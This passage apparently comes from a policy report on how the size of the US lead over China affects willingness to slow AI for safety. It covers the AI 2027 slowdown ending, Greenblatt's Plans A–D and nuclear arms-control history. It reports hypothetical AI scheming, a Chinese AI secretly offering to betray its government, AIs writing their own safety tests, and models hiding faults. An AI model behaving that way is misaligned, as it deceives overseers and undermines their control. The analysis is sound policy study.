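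The company then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. This makes it less capable, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but researchers can see what it is planning. They use it to test training methods until one produces the goals they intended, and the result is Safer-2 in January 2028.

Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months. Its two-month lead is gone by December, as it would be after a full pause of that length. OpenBrain then relies on compute to get back in front. In November the president had used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20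 to 50 percent, or from twice China's share to five times. Another 20 percent is in American hands, but it is spread over small sites, needed for critical services or otherwise too hard to gather and secure.

By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. This is partly because American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow Chinese progress by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February.

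Pooling the compute also ends the race among American companies. In July 2027 OpenBrain's domestic competitors were roughly six months behind it, and they would have gained on it during the slowdown too. Once they join its project, only China can overtake OpenBrain. China could not steal chips over a network, so the American advantage in chips outlasts the advantage in models.

But this protection alarms China. In December the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, yet China fears that OpenBrain's extra compute will soon give the US a lead too large to close. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the US refuses. Opponents of a wide lead predict this kind of reaction, although here China is reacting to the lead it expects the US to gain.

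### What has to go right

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. A scenario can show that each step could lead to the next, but not that the whole chain of events is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the results of both 6–4 votes, so the votes are not evidence of what a real committee would do. The scenario was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, but "AI 2027" does not report how often players with a lead chose to slow down.

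The slowdown ending depends first on someone detecting Agent-4's scheming. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that no one would, in which case the committee would have had no reason to vote on a slowdown.

The slowdown ending also depends on a few months being enough time for the safety work. Researchers develop Safer-2 in about a month with the help of Safer-1. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up other AI research, by a factor of 20, the same work would take about 20 months without AI, which only a wide lead could cover. A narrow lead is enough in the story because AI does most of the safety research. Some readers thought the ending needed too much luck, and the authors say its technical assumptions are optimistic.

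The American slowdown does not make Chinese AI safer. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause and a joint project, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and they reach no agreement. A treaty follows only in July 2028, after both sides have superhuman AI. Even then, the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The US benefits because its AI is both loyal and stronger. If the Chinese AI had been stronger, making the American AI safe would have achieved much less.

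### With half or twice the lead

If DeepCent had been only one month behind when the committee voted, and everything else had happened on the same dates, it would have caught up in November, when OpenBrain was only beginning to collect the extra compute. OpenBrain would then have trailed for about two months before Safer-2 was ready. It might still have recovered with five times the compute, but DeepCent could have used its better AI to speed up its own research while it was ahead. Fewer committee members might have accepted that risk, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision.

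With a four-month lead, OpenBrain could have finished Safer-2 with about a month to spare, even without its competitors' compute. Extra time would also have been useful in April 2028, when some researchers beg for longer to check Safer-4, the first superintelligent model, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. OpenBrain goes ahead anyway because DeepCent is close behind.

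A longer lead would thus have made the slowdown a smaller sacrifice and less dangerous, but it might not have made anyone more willing to choose it. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders refuse to stop when they are three months ahead. In the slowdown ending, the president could offer China a deal as soon as the US regains the lead, but he decides to try to win outright. All these leads are narrow, and Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to D cover a wider range of leads.

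### Criticism, revisions and a different plan

Most public criticism has been about the dates. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeated his earlier view that the scenario was "a work of fiction" that people were taking too seriously. He was responding to the authors' decision in July 2025 to push their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers back by a year and a half. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a further revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The authors also pointed out that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. The revised forecast was published by early January 2026, before Mythos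 Preview and the other models of that year.

A later start would not change the argument about the lead very much. AI Futures Project expects similar events if the story starts in 2030 or 2035, because the events depend more on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research than on the start date. Slower improvement at that stage would matter more. AI Futures Project considers a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible, and at the slow end AI would contribute less to each month of safety work.

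AI 2027's choice of a single dominant American company is a more serious weakness. By early 2026 several companies were competing for first place, so the variant gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. Each company believes it will lose if it slows down. As in the 2013 race model, the leader can delay by only a month before the others catch up, unless the government slows all three.

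The group's own recommendation relies on a deal between the US and China rather than on using up a lead. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the two countries first agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of safety work, instead of in the next few years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check on them. The leader would then lose much of its advantage in ideas but keep its weights and compute.

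## Greenblatt's Plans A to D: how much lead each plan needs

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, set out four responses to the danger of misaligned AI. The plans differ in how hard governments and companies are willing to work to prevent the worst outcome, a takeover in which people lose control to AI systems.

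### From ten employees to a treaty

Plan D is roughly the world as it is. Perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of an AI policy think tank. They cannot stop their employer from training more capable systems. In Plan C, the leading company is willing to slow down for several months. In Plan B, the US government tries to gain time by sabotaging rival projects. Plan A is an international agreement to slow down, with real enforcement.

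AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario for Plan A. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of its authors, also drafted a Plan C roadmap, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes. The table combines the original plans with these later versions.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead or delay | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and Chinese governments, together | Ten years' delay, with superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | 19% (earlier estimate 7%) |
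| B | The US government, against China | A lead that the government extends through sabotage | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company | A lead of 1 to 12 months, most of which it spends | Between A and D |
| D | About ten employees in each company | No deliberate delay | 45% |

The essay on political will reports these percentages, which are Greenblatt's. His first estimates implied that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84 percent. The revised figure for Plan A lowers that reduction to 58 percent. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox a similar estimate for Plan A, about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at only 5 to 20 percent.

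These are personal judgments, and they do not isolate the effect of extra time. Governments that could agree on Plan A would also take the danger more seriously and put more effort into safety, which should lower the risk even without a delay. The roadmap's wording is also more pessimistic than the percentages. It calls takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, although Plan C involves more effort than Plan D, to which Greenblatt gives a 45 percent risk. Both can be true if takeover is only the most likely of several outcomes, but the roadmap is a rough draft and the two may conflict.

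In Plan C, the lead is measured between the leading company and its nearest less careful competitor, American or foreign. The roadmap also applies Plan C to a US government that regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, but is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects. The national lead is the one that matters for that government, and the three to seven months measured in late 2026 fall within Plan C's range. A lead counts as wide only from the top of Plan C's range upward.

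### Will and lead are separate inputs

Suppose a leader is L months ahead and is willing to accept a delay of W months. If the follower keeps its normal pace and the leader refuses to fall behind, the delay can be no longer than the smaller of the two:

G = min(W, L).

A leader that is eighteen months ahead but unwilling to slow down gains no time for safety. A leader that would accept a year's delay but is only two months ahead gains two months. Widening the second leader's lead to six months would triple the time it gains, while widening the first leader's lead would change nothing. Persuasion helps only the first leader, because the second is already willing to delay for longer than its lead allows.

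*AI 2027* varies political will while holding the lead fixed, but it is fiction, so real cases are better evidence. The essay on political will gives one in which the lead hardly matters. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This would not slow AI development, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, yet screening was not mandatory as of mid-2026. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gave Anthropic its highest score, 35 percent. A company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59 percent. A company would not need a wide lead to adopt any one of these practices, since some competitor already follows it, though adopting all of them at once might slow the company somewhat.

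The essay concludes that will is the bottleneck. Its author runs an organization that tries to persuade policymakers, and acknowledges this as a conflict of interest. The author also criticizes Greenblatt's framework for treating will as fixed, when advocates can try to increase it. The essay counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. They make up only about 7 percent of Congress, and discussing a danger takes much less commitment than accepting a delay with serious drawbacks.

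Will and lead can also affect each other. The essay attributes companies' failure to adopt known safety practices to competitive pressure, which suggests that a wider lead might increase W. Those who expect complacency think a wider lead would reduce it. The formula alone isn't enough to settle this disagreement, which requires evidence about whether leaders with more room would accept a longer or a shorter delay.

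### What a willing leader can do without a lead

When W is larger than L, an agreement is the obvious way to get the rest of the delay, because a follower that also slows down no longer closes the gap. The roadmap describes two other ways.

One option is for the leading company to stop and let others overtake it, which the roadmap calls "self immolation". The company would move all its resources to safety research and offer the results to whoever took the lead. Stopping would also signal to governments that the danger is real, and the company's sacrifice would make that signal more credible. But the new leader might not use the research, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to the plan. The frontier would also keep advancing at the second company's pace, so the world would gain little time unless stopping persuaded others to slow down.

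The other depends on where the follower's progress comes from. If American companies coordinate with each other but have weak security, and China advances mostly by using leaked models and methods, then slowing the US also slows China. The roadmap says an early slowdown would then be "basically free". It suggests that American companies could advance only as fast as China would by default, an approach it calls "China match". In the earlier arithmetic, the follower's pace r falls with the leader's pace f, so the gap r − f stays near zero and the lead lasts a long time. Kokotajlo reasons similarly when he recommends that the US regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

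China-matching gains less time if China can advance without copying, as Chan's testimony suggests it partly can. A government that tried this strategy would also have to notice quickly if China sped up on its own.

### The older argument for a margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a leader should keep a margin for safety before Greenblatt wrote his plans. He did so in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a national superintelligence project into the mainstream. A margin is a larger L in the formula above. It lets the leader slow down but doesn't ensure that it will.

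Plan C does assume a leader willing to slow down, but Greenblatt and Larsen still expect a bias toward continuing. They assume the leader would by default accept a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning. Such a leader might keep much of its lead in reserve against competitors and use little of it for safety.

Newer versions of the argument also treat a lead as leverage in international negotiations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, proposes extending the US lead for this purpose and to gain time for managing risks. A lead could then support Plan C, if the US uses it to slow down alone, or Plan A, if the US trades it for an agreement.

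### The dispute over which plan to serve

People who want a slowdown disagree about whether the US should try to widen its lead with export controls on advanced chips. Supporters say that controls would give the US extra time to work on safety if there is no agreement. They want policies that help under Plans B and C, which they consider much more likely than Plan A. Some also expect American superintelligence to be safer than Chinese superintelligence, or to reflect better values.

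Opponents accept that controls help Plan B but think they may spoil the negotiations that Plan A needs. They argue that China is unlikely to sign a deal that leaves it permanently behind, because its government believes it can catch up and is determined not to be technologically inferior again. The US would therefore have to wait for China to catch up or give up some of its own capabilities. The wider the lead, the more the US would have to give up for an equal deal, and the harder it would be to persuade American voters to accept it. Controls also antagonize the Chinese leaders who would have to agree to the deal.

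AI Futures Project expects a US lead to have the opposite effect on China. In its scenario, as quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the US has a significant lead in capability and compute in 2029, and falling behind becomes more frightening as AI grows more powerful. hardlyworking1 infers that a treaty would be harder to reach if the US lost its lead. Alexander (2026) likewise argues in *Introducing Plan A* that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text, so he is not an independent judge of it.

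The two arguments are compatible because they concern different governments. A wide lead may make China more willing to accept a tie and the US less willing to offer one. If so, the best lead for Plan A is large enough to worry China but small enough that the US would trade it away. Neither side has evidence of how large that is. The trade could be very favorable to the US. If the US slowed down alone from a six-month lead and China kept its pace, the US could gain about six months. In AI 2040, the US accepts equal limits on capability and gets a ten-year delay.

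Opponents of controls would first offer China a joint framework. They would impose controls only if China refused, and would explicitly promise to lift them if it joined. Governments use sanctions in a similar way when they tie them to another country's conduct. Until the US has the will for Plan A, opponents would prepare for it and avoid starting on Plan B. Supporters reply that nobody outside the White House can choose the order of these steps, so advocates have to judge a policy by how it would perform across several plans, each with some chance of happening. They add that waiting has drawbacks too. They doubt that relaxing controls without getting anything in return would make an agreement much more likely, and think it might make one less likely.

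Opponents also question whether controls help Plan C at all, since they think superintelligence would be just as dangerous whether an American or a Chinese company built it. The roadmap's assumptions suggest that controls help if the careful leader's nearest competitor is Chinese, because slowing that company gives the leader more time. If another American company is closer, controls on China don't change the leader's margin, and only domestic regulation or an agreement between the companies would increase it.

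### Whether to pause early or late

The roadmap advises a company in Plan C to pause late. The company should keep scaling until its AIs would be capable enough to take over AI research and safety work if people could trust them, and then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. A late pause is more productive because more capable AIs do more safety work each month. For example, if AIs tripled the pace of safety research at an early stage and multiplied it by ten later, an early six-month pause would produce 18 months' worth of unassisted work, and a late one would produce 60 months' worth.

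A late pause is hard to time. In AI 2040's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AIs outperform top experts, according to a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes. A company that noticed the threshold a month late would have used half of that time. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to overshoot in practice. They also accept some risk of losing control before the pause in exchange for more time at the end. The company also has to keep part of its lead in reserve, because the AIs will need time to proceed safely after they take over the work. A company with a one-month lead could therefore pause for less than a month.

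Gan finds that a late slowdown can raise the chance of catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. The hope in the roadmap is that the leader's AIs will stay ahead of competitors after the pause or find a way to stall them. If they do neither, the company will have used up its lead when a less careful rival is most dangerous.

A wide lead makes timing less critical. According to the roadmap, a company with a large lead could pause early and still have enough time for a second pause near the threshold, although such a lead is unlikely in Plan C. A company with a narrow lead has time for only one serious pause, so it has to choose the right moment.

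*Slowing AI* also says that time near dangerous capability is more valuable than time long before it, though it leaves open how much more. It argues that slowing AI now mostly does not use up the opportunity to slow it later, because a policy that works now makes similar policies more likely in future. This argument applies better to laws than to leads, because a law can stay in force for years, while a company that gives up three months of its lead to slow down must regain those months before it can use them again.

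### Whether the first months are worth the most

How quickly extra time loses its value depends on how many problems researchers have to solve. Suppose that researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving one key problem without any delay, and that each extra six months halves the chance that it remains unsolved. The table compares this case with one in which they must solve four such problems, all independent.

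| Extra time | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 6 months | 75% | 32% |
| 12 months | 88% | 59% |
| 18 months | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the first six months add 25 percentage points and the next six add about half as much. With four problems, the second six months add slightly more than the first. A narrow lead would therefore provide most of the benefit if there is one problem, but only part of it if there are four. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

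Kokotajlo's view resembles the second. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the work would probably take more than a year. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and some may have to restart training with a different design. Very capable AIs could also hide their faults until it was too late to correct them, so a successful test would not show that the work was finished. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short with only human researchers, but a few years might be enough with trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed. If he is right, every lead in Plan C's range is probably too short, and so are wide leads of little more than a year.

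Alexander gives several reasons why Plan A lasts no longer than a decade or two. Governments may abandon the agreement, as they have abandoned arms control treaties. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using those could reach runaway self-improvement after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller hidden projects do the same. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that safe AI might help prevent. Most of these concerns build up over years, so they are weak reasons to oppose a unilateral slowdown of a few months.

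Some people want to stop for much longer. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists this as Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". In the discussion of AI 2040 on LessWrong, one reader proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips and many of the chips themselves. The reader argued that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild before they could race again. Another participant replied that a pause brings much less benefit if researchers cannot use more capable AIs during it. The first reader was counting instead on better relations between the great powers. Over a century, they might become as friendly as France and Germany are now, and could then restart AI development with much less reason to race.

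## Nuclear arms: monopoly, missile gap and parity

No government has tried any of Greenblatt's plans, so the best evidence on how leaders treat a technological lead comes from nuclear weapons. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in these weapons for most of the 25 years after 1945. The table compares four moments from the nuclear record.

| Period | Actual US position | What Americans believed | What the US did |
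|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | About four years ahead | Up to eight years ahead | Offered to give up its bombs in stages, and built more |
| 1957–1961 | Level or ahead in deployed long-range missiles | Falling behind | Built more missiles |
| 1958–1963 | Ahead overall, behind in the largest weapons | Much the same | Paused tests until 1961, then accepted a ban on all but underground tests |
| 1972 | Behind in missile launchers, ahead in warheads | Much the same | Limited launchers and missile defenses, but not warheads |

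### The monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The US tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but most officials expected the US monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good uranium and compared their industry to an oxcart. By July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and it repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test.

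In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no government could veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why the order of steps favored the US. The Soviets would first have to allow a survey of their resources, while the US would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. If the process broke down early, the US would have learned Soviet secrets and given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

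The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order: countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, before any international authority existed. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the US could use its monopoly to coerce others. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan had no chance of being adopted because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*.

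The US nuclear monopoly is the clearest case of a wide lead causing complacency. Zaidi and Dafoe found that most American policymakers did not worry enough about an arms race because they were sure they could stay ahead for the decade or so they planned for. Many also thought the monopoly gave them diplomatic power. But a smaller lead might not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin began a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

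The US raced harder after its monopoly ended. It responded to the Soviet test by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952, three years before the Soviets, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. American support for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union also grew after 1950. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence about the US lead may have limited such support in the 1940s. This complacency kept the US from making a serious offer, but it may also have made war less likely.

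### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans, shocked by Soviet missile tests and the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the forecasts made before 1961 and the actual number of missiles. The figures for September 1961 come from an intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

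| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers |
| | *Actual number* | *2 at the end of 1960* |

The US had its first working ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and had at least as many in place as the Soviet Union throughout these years.

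Much of the error arose because politicians compared analysts' estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build with the number the US planned to build. The Defense Department did not begin to estimate what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960. High numbers also benefited the Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, the Democrats, who wanted to win the 1960 election, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

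The 1961 estimate attributed the low number to a Soviet decision to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Fear of being behind had been an argument for more American missiles, but the US did not slow down once it knew it was ahead. In November 1962 President Kennedy told the West German chancellor that superior forces had let the US have its way over Cuba, and that the West should strengthen them further.

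### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

During the same years, the US stopped all nuclear testing. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the decision mainly to public fear of radioactive fallout and President Eisenhower's concern for America's image. The Soviets announced a halt in March 1958. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same. The three countries hurried through some last tests, and on October 31 they began talks on a permanent ban.

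The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Pentagon and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a halt because they thought testing kept the US ahead in weapons technology, so this is a case of a leader agreeing to slow down. But the US halt depended on the Soviet Union, the follower, stopping too. When the Soviets resumed testing on September 1, 1961, Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks, though he waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Much of the testing that the pause had prevented happened soon afterwards, as the two countries set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the 231 atmospheric tests that they and Britain had held from 1953 through 1958.

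A permanent ban on all nuclear tests failed over inspections. Scientists from both sides had agreed in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect almost any test in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The US at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Kennedy eventually considered 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3 and would go no higher. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A follower has a reason to refuse verification if it is further behind than its rival believes, which makes a wide lead an obstacle even when both sides want a deal.

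The solution was to ban only tests that each side could detect from outside. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a limited ban because it avoided the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The American nuclear lead helped the test ban treaty win support at home. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the US "clearly ahead" in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They thought the Soviets led in very large weapons and would keep that lead under the treaty, but they did not consider such weapons important. Their most serious worry was that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant. They supported the treaty on condition that the US carry out an "aggressive" program of underground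 tests and stay ready to resume the tests it banned. All but one of the witnesses before the Senate committee also believed that the US had nuclear superiority, according to a speech in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a copy of the Senate debate.

Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary, told senators that the 1963 test ban treaty might even widen the US lead, because the US was better at underground testing. The Joint Chiefs were less hopeful and expected the Soviets to catch up in small nuclear weapons. Either way, the US did not have to give up much. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which by one tentative official estimate may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. But Burr and Montford note that it also made underground testing routine, which helped the arms race continue. It was more like an AI safety rule than an AI slowdown.

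### SALT I

By the late 1960s the Soviets were building ICBMs rapidly. They had turned down President Johnson's proposals for serious talks until late in his term, but became more interested as they approached equality. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The first froze ICBM launchers for five years at about 1,050 for the US and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and submarine launchers at 656 and 740 (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). This allowed the Soviets about 38 percent more launchers in total. But the US was ahead in MIRV technology, which lets one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, and the agreement did not limit it. The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles.

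President Nixon wrote that the Soviets had "closed the gap". He chose these limits because he wanted to stop them from pulling ahead, not because he thought the arms race too dangerous to win. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) quotes a 1969 memo in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, hoped to preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

Congress limited what the US could build. The administration wanted twelve missile defense sites, but in August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase, which had two sites, only because the vice president broke a tie. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy then supported strict limits, since a treaty could hold the Soviets to the level Congress was willing to fund. When they later thought Congress might pay for four sites, they demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets refused, and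 Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would agree only to equality.

Leaving MIRVs out of the deal turned out badly for the US. According to a Wilson Center paper, Nixon and Kissinger had gambled on the technology to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would develop their own. The US had tried to protect its lead by keeping MIRVs unrestricted, and the Soviets used the same freedom to catch up.

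### Whether parity or superiority made agreement possible

Many people who worked on arms control concluded that agreement needs parity. If the two sides are roughly equal, they can accept equal limits without either having to abandon its hope of catching up. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin held that arms control should aim for stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Schelling thought the 1972 agreements fitted this aim well, because rough parity in launchers made a disarming first strike extremely difficult. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise list parity among the changes that might have made a deal possible in 1946, though they consider it a distant possibility.

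More recent historians give superiority a larger role. Maurer shows that American officials pursued advantage and stability at the same time, and he argues in *War on the Rocks* that from the start of the Cold War, the US used arms control to protect its superiority. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) makes a similar case about START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range weapons. The US got cuts in the heavy Soviet missiles it feared most and left its own advanced weapons relatively unrestricted. If Cameron is right, one of the deepest cuts of the Cold War came when the US was gaining the upper hand.

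Historians disagree partly because they count different things. In 1972 the Soviets led in launchers and the Americans in technology, so one historian can call the result parity and another can call it a US attempt to keep an edge. The cases support a narrower claim than either side makes. The US could agree to the test ban while it was ahead because it gave up little and the ban needed no inspectors. Limits on both sides' main weapons came only after the Soviets had a large enough force to bargain with. START I fits this pattern because the Soviets had a large arsenal by then, even if they bargained badly.

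There is also disagreement about whether the country that is behind stops building once it catches up. Paul Nitze, one of the SALT negotiators, thought the US had held back because it expected the Soviets to do the same. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he found that Soviet conduct could mean they would stop at parity or that they wanted superiority. According to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, conservatives who hoped to regain the lead had no easy alternative because of "the twin obstacles of technology and cost".

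The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different explanation, which has little to do with the balance of power. They argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal secrets that a rival could use in war. This fits both Khrushchev's refusal of inspectors and the 1963 treaty, which each side could check from a distance.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

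Writers on AI disagree about how much of the nuclear experience applies to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic. It applies Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from a civilian product and when the weapon is separate from the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, so a treaty covering all of it is unlikely to succeed.

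The most obvious difficulty is that a model's capabilities can't be counted the way missile silos can, since silos are large and stay in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to count advanced chips instead, much as nuclear inspectors track the uranium and plutonium that bombs require. Baker, whose work it covers, thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. But limits on chips could have the same weakness as SALT I, under which the two sides froze their launchers and then put more warheads on each one. AI companies could likewise use better algorithms to get more from each chip.

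The missile gap suggests that estimates of the US lead in AI will be unreliable. Americans misjudged the size of the Soviet missile force for about four years, even though missiles can be counted. Estimates of the AI lead already differ by several months, and the companies and officials who publish them often stand to gain from a particular answer.

Another difference is that governments owned the bomb programs in the 1940s and 1950s, so Eisenhower could order a stop to American tests. Private companies build AI, and a president who wanted to slow them would need legal powers over several competitors at once. AI is also already a large part of the economy, and its dangers are harder to see. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the world had watched atomic bombs destroy two cities before the talks of 1946 began. Fallout later gave the public a reason to demand a test ban, whereas a slowdown in AI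 might have to begin before any comparable harm.

The biggest difference between nuclear arms and AI may be how much a lead is worth. Once a country has enough weapons to survive an attack and destroy the attacker, more weapons add little. The Soviets could tolerate an American lead in 1972 because they could still retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau in AI. A lead may even compound through recursive self-improvement. If a country six months ahead improved 10 percent faster than its rival, after two years it would be 8.4 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace, and its speed advantage might also have grown.

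The Soviets raced until they were level with the United States and then negotiated. If leads in AI compound, China could not count on doing the same. The American lead in late 2026 is narrow enough to resemble the nuclear near-parity of 1972, but it might soon widen.

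## US policy when the lead looked wide and when it looked narrow, 2023–2026

Recent AI policy tests the question more directly than nuclear history does, but over a much shorter period. Since 2023, Americans have at different times believed they were years, months or weeks ahead of China in AI. We would expect the government to have done least about safety when the lead looked wide if wide leads cause complacency, or when it looked narrow if narrow leads cause racing. The table compares four moments.

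| Period | Estimates of the US lead at the time | What the US government did about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Three years or more | Made AI companies report on safety and signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| January–July 2025 | A little over four months | Revoked the reporting rules and made dominance its main goal |
| April–June 2026 | Six to twelve months | Called off a voluntary review of new models, adopted a weaker one, then forced two models offline for 18 days |
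| July 2026 | Weeks to about six months | Kept the voluntary review |

None of these measures limited how fast companies could develop more capable models. The comparison therefore tests a government's willingness to take fairly mild precautions, which are easier to accept than a slowdown.

### Three meanings of complacency

A leader may relax its efforts to stay ahead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned against this in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). It expected the gap with China to widen if trends continued and chip controls kept hampering Chinese companies, but added that the US "cannot afford to be complacent". Such complacency has little to do with safety, and the usual response to it is to speed up.

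A leader may also put off safety work because there seems to be plenty of time. This would be the strongest argument against a wide lead, but examples are hard to find in the AI debate, and the closest is still the US nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. Officials who resist AI safety measures more often argue that there is no time to lose. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the military to adopt AI quickly because "speed wins". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that he added that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

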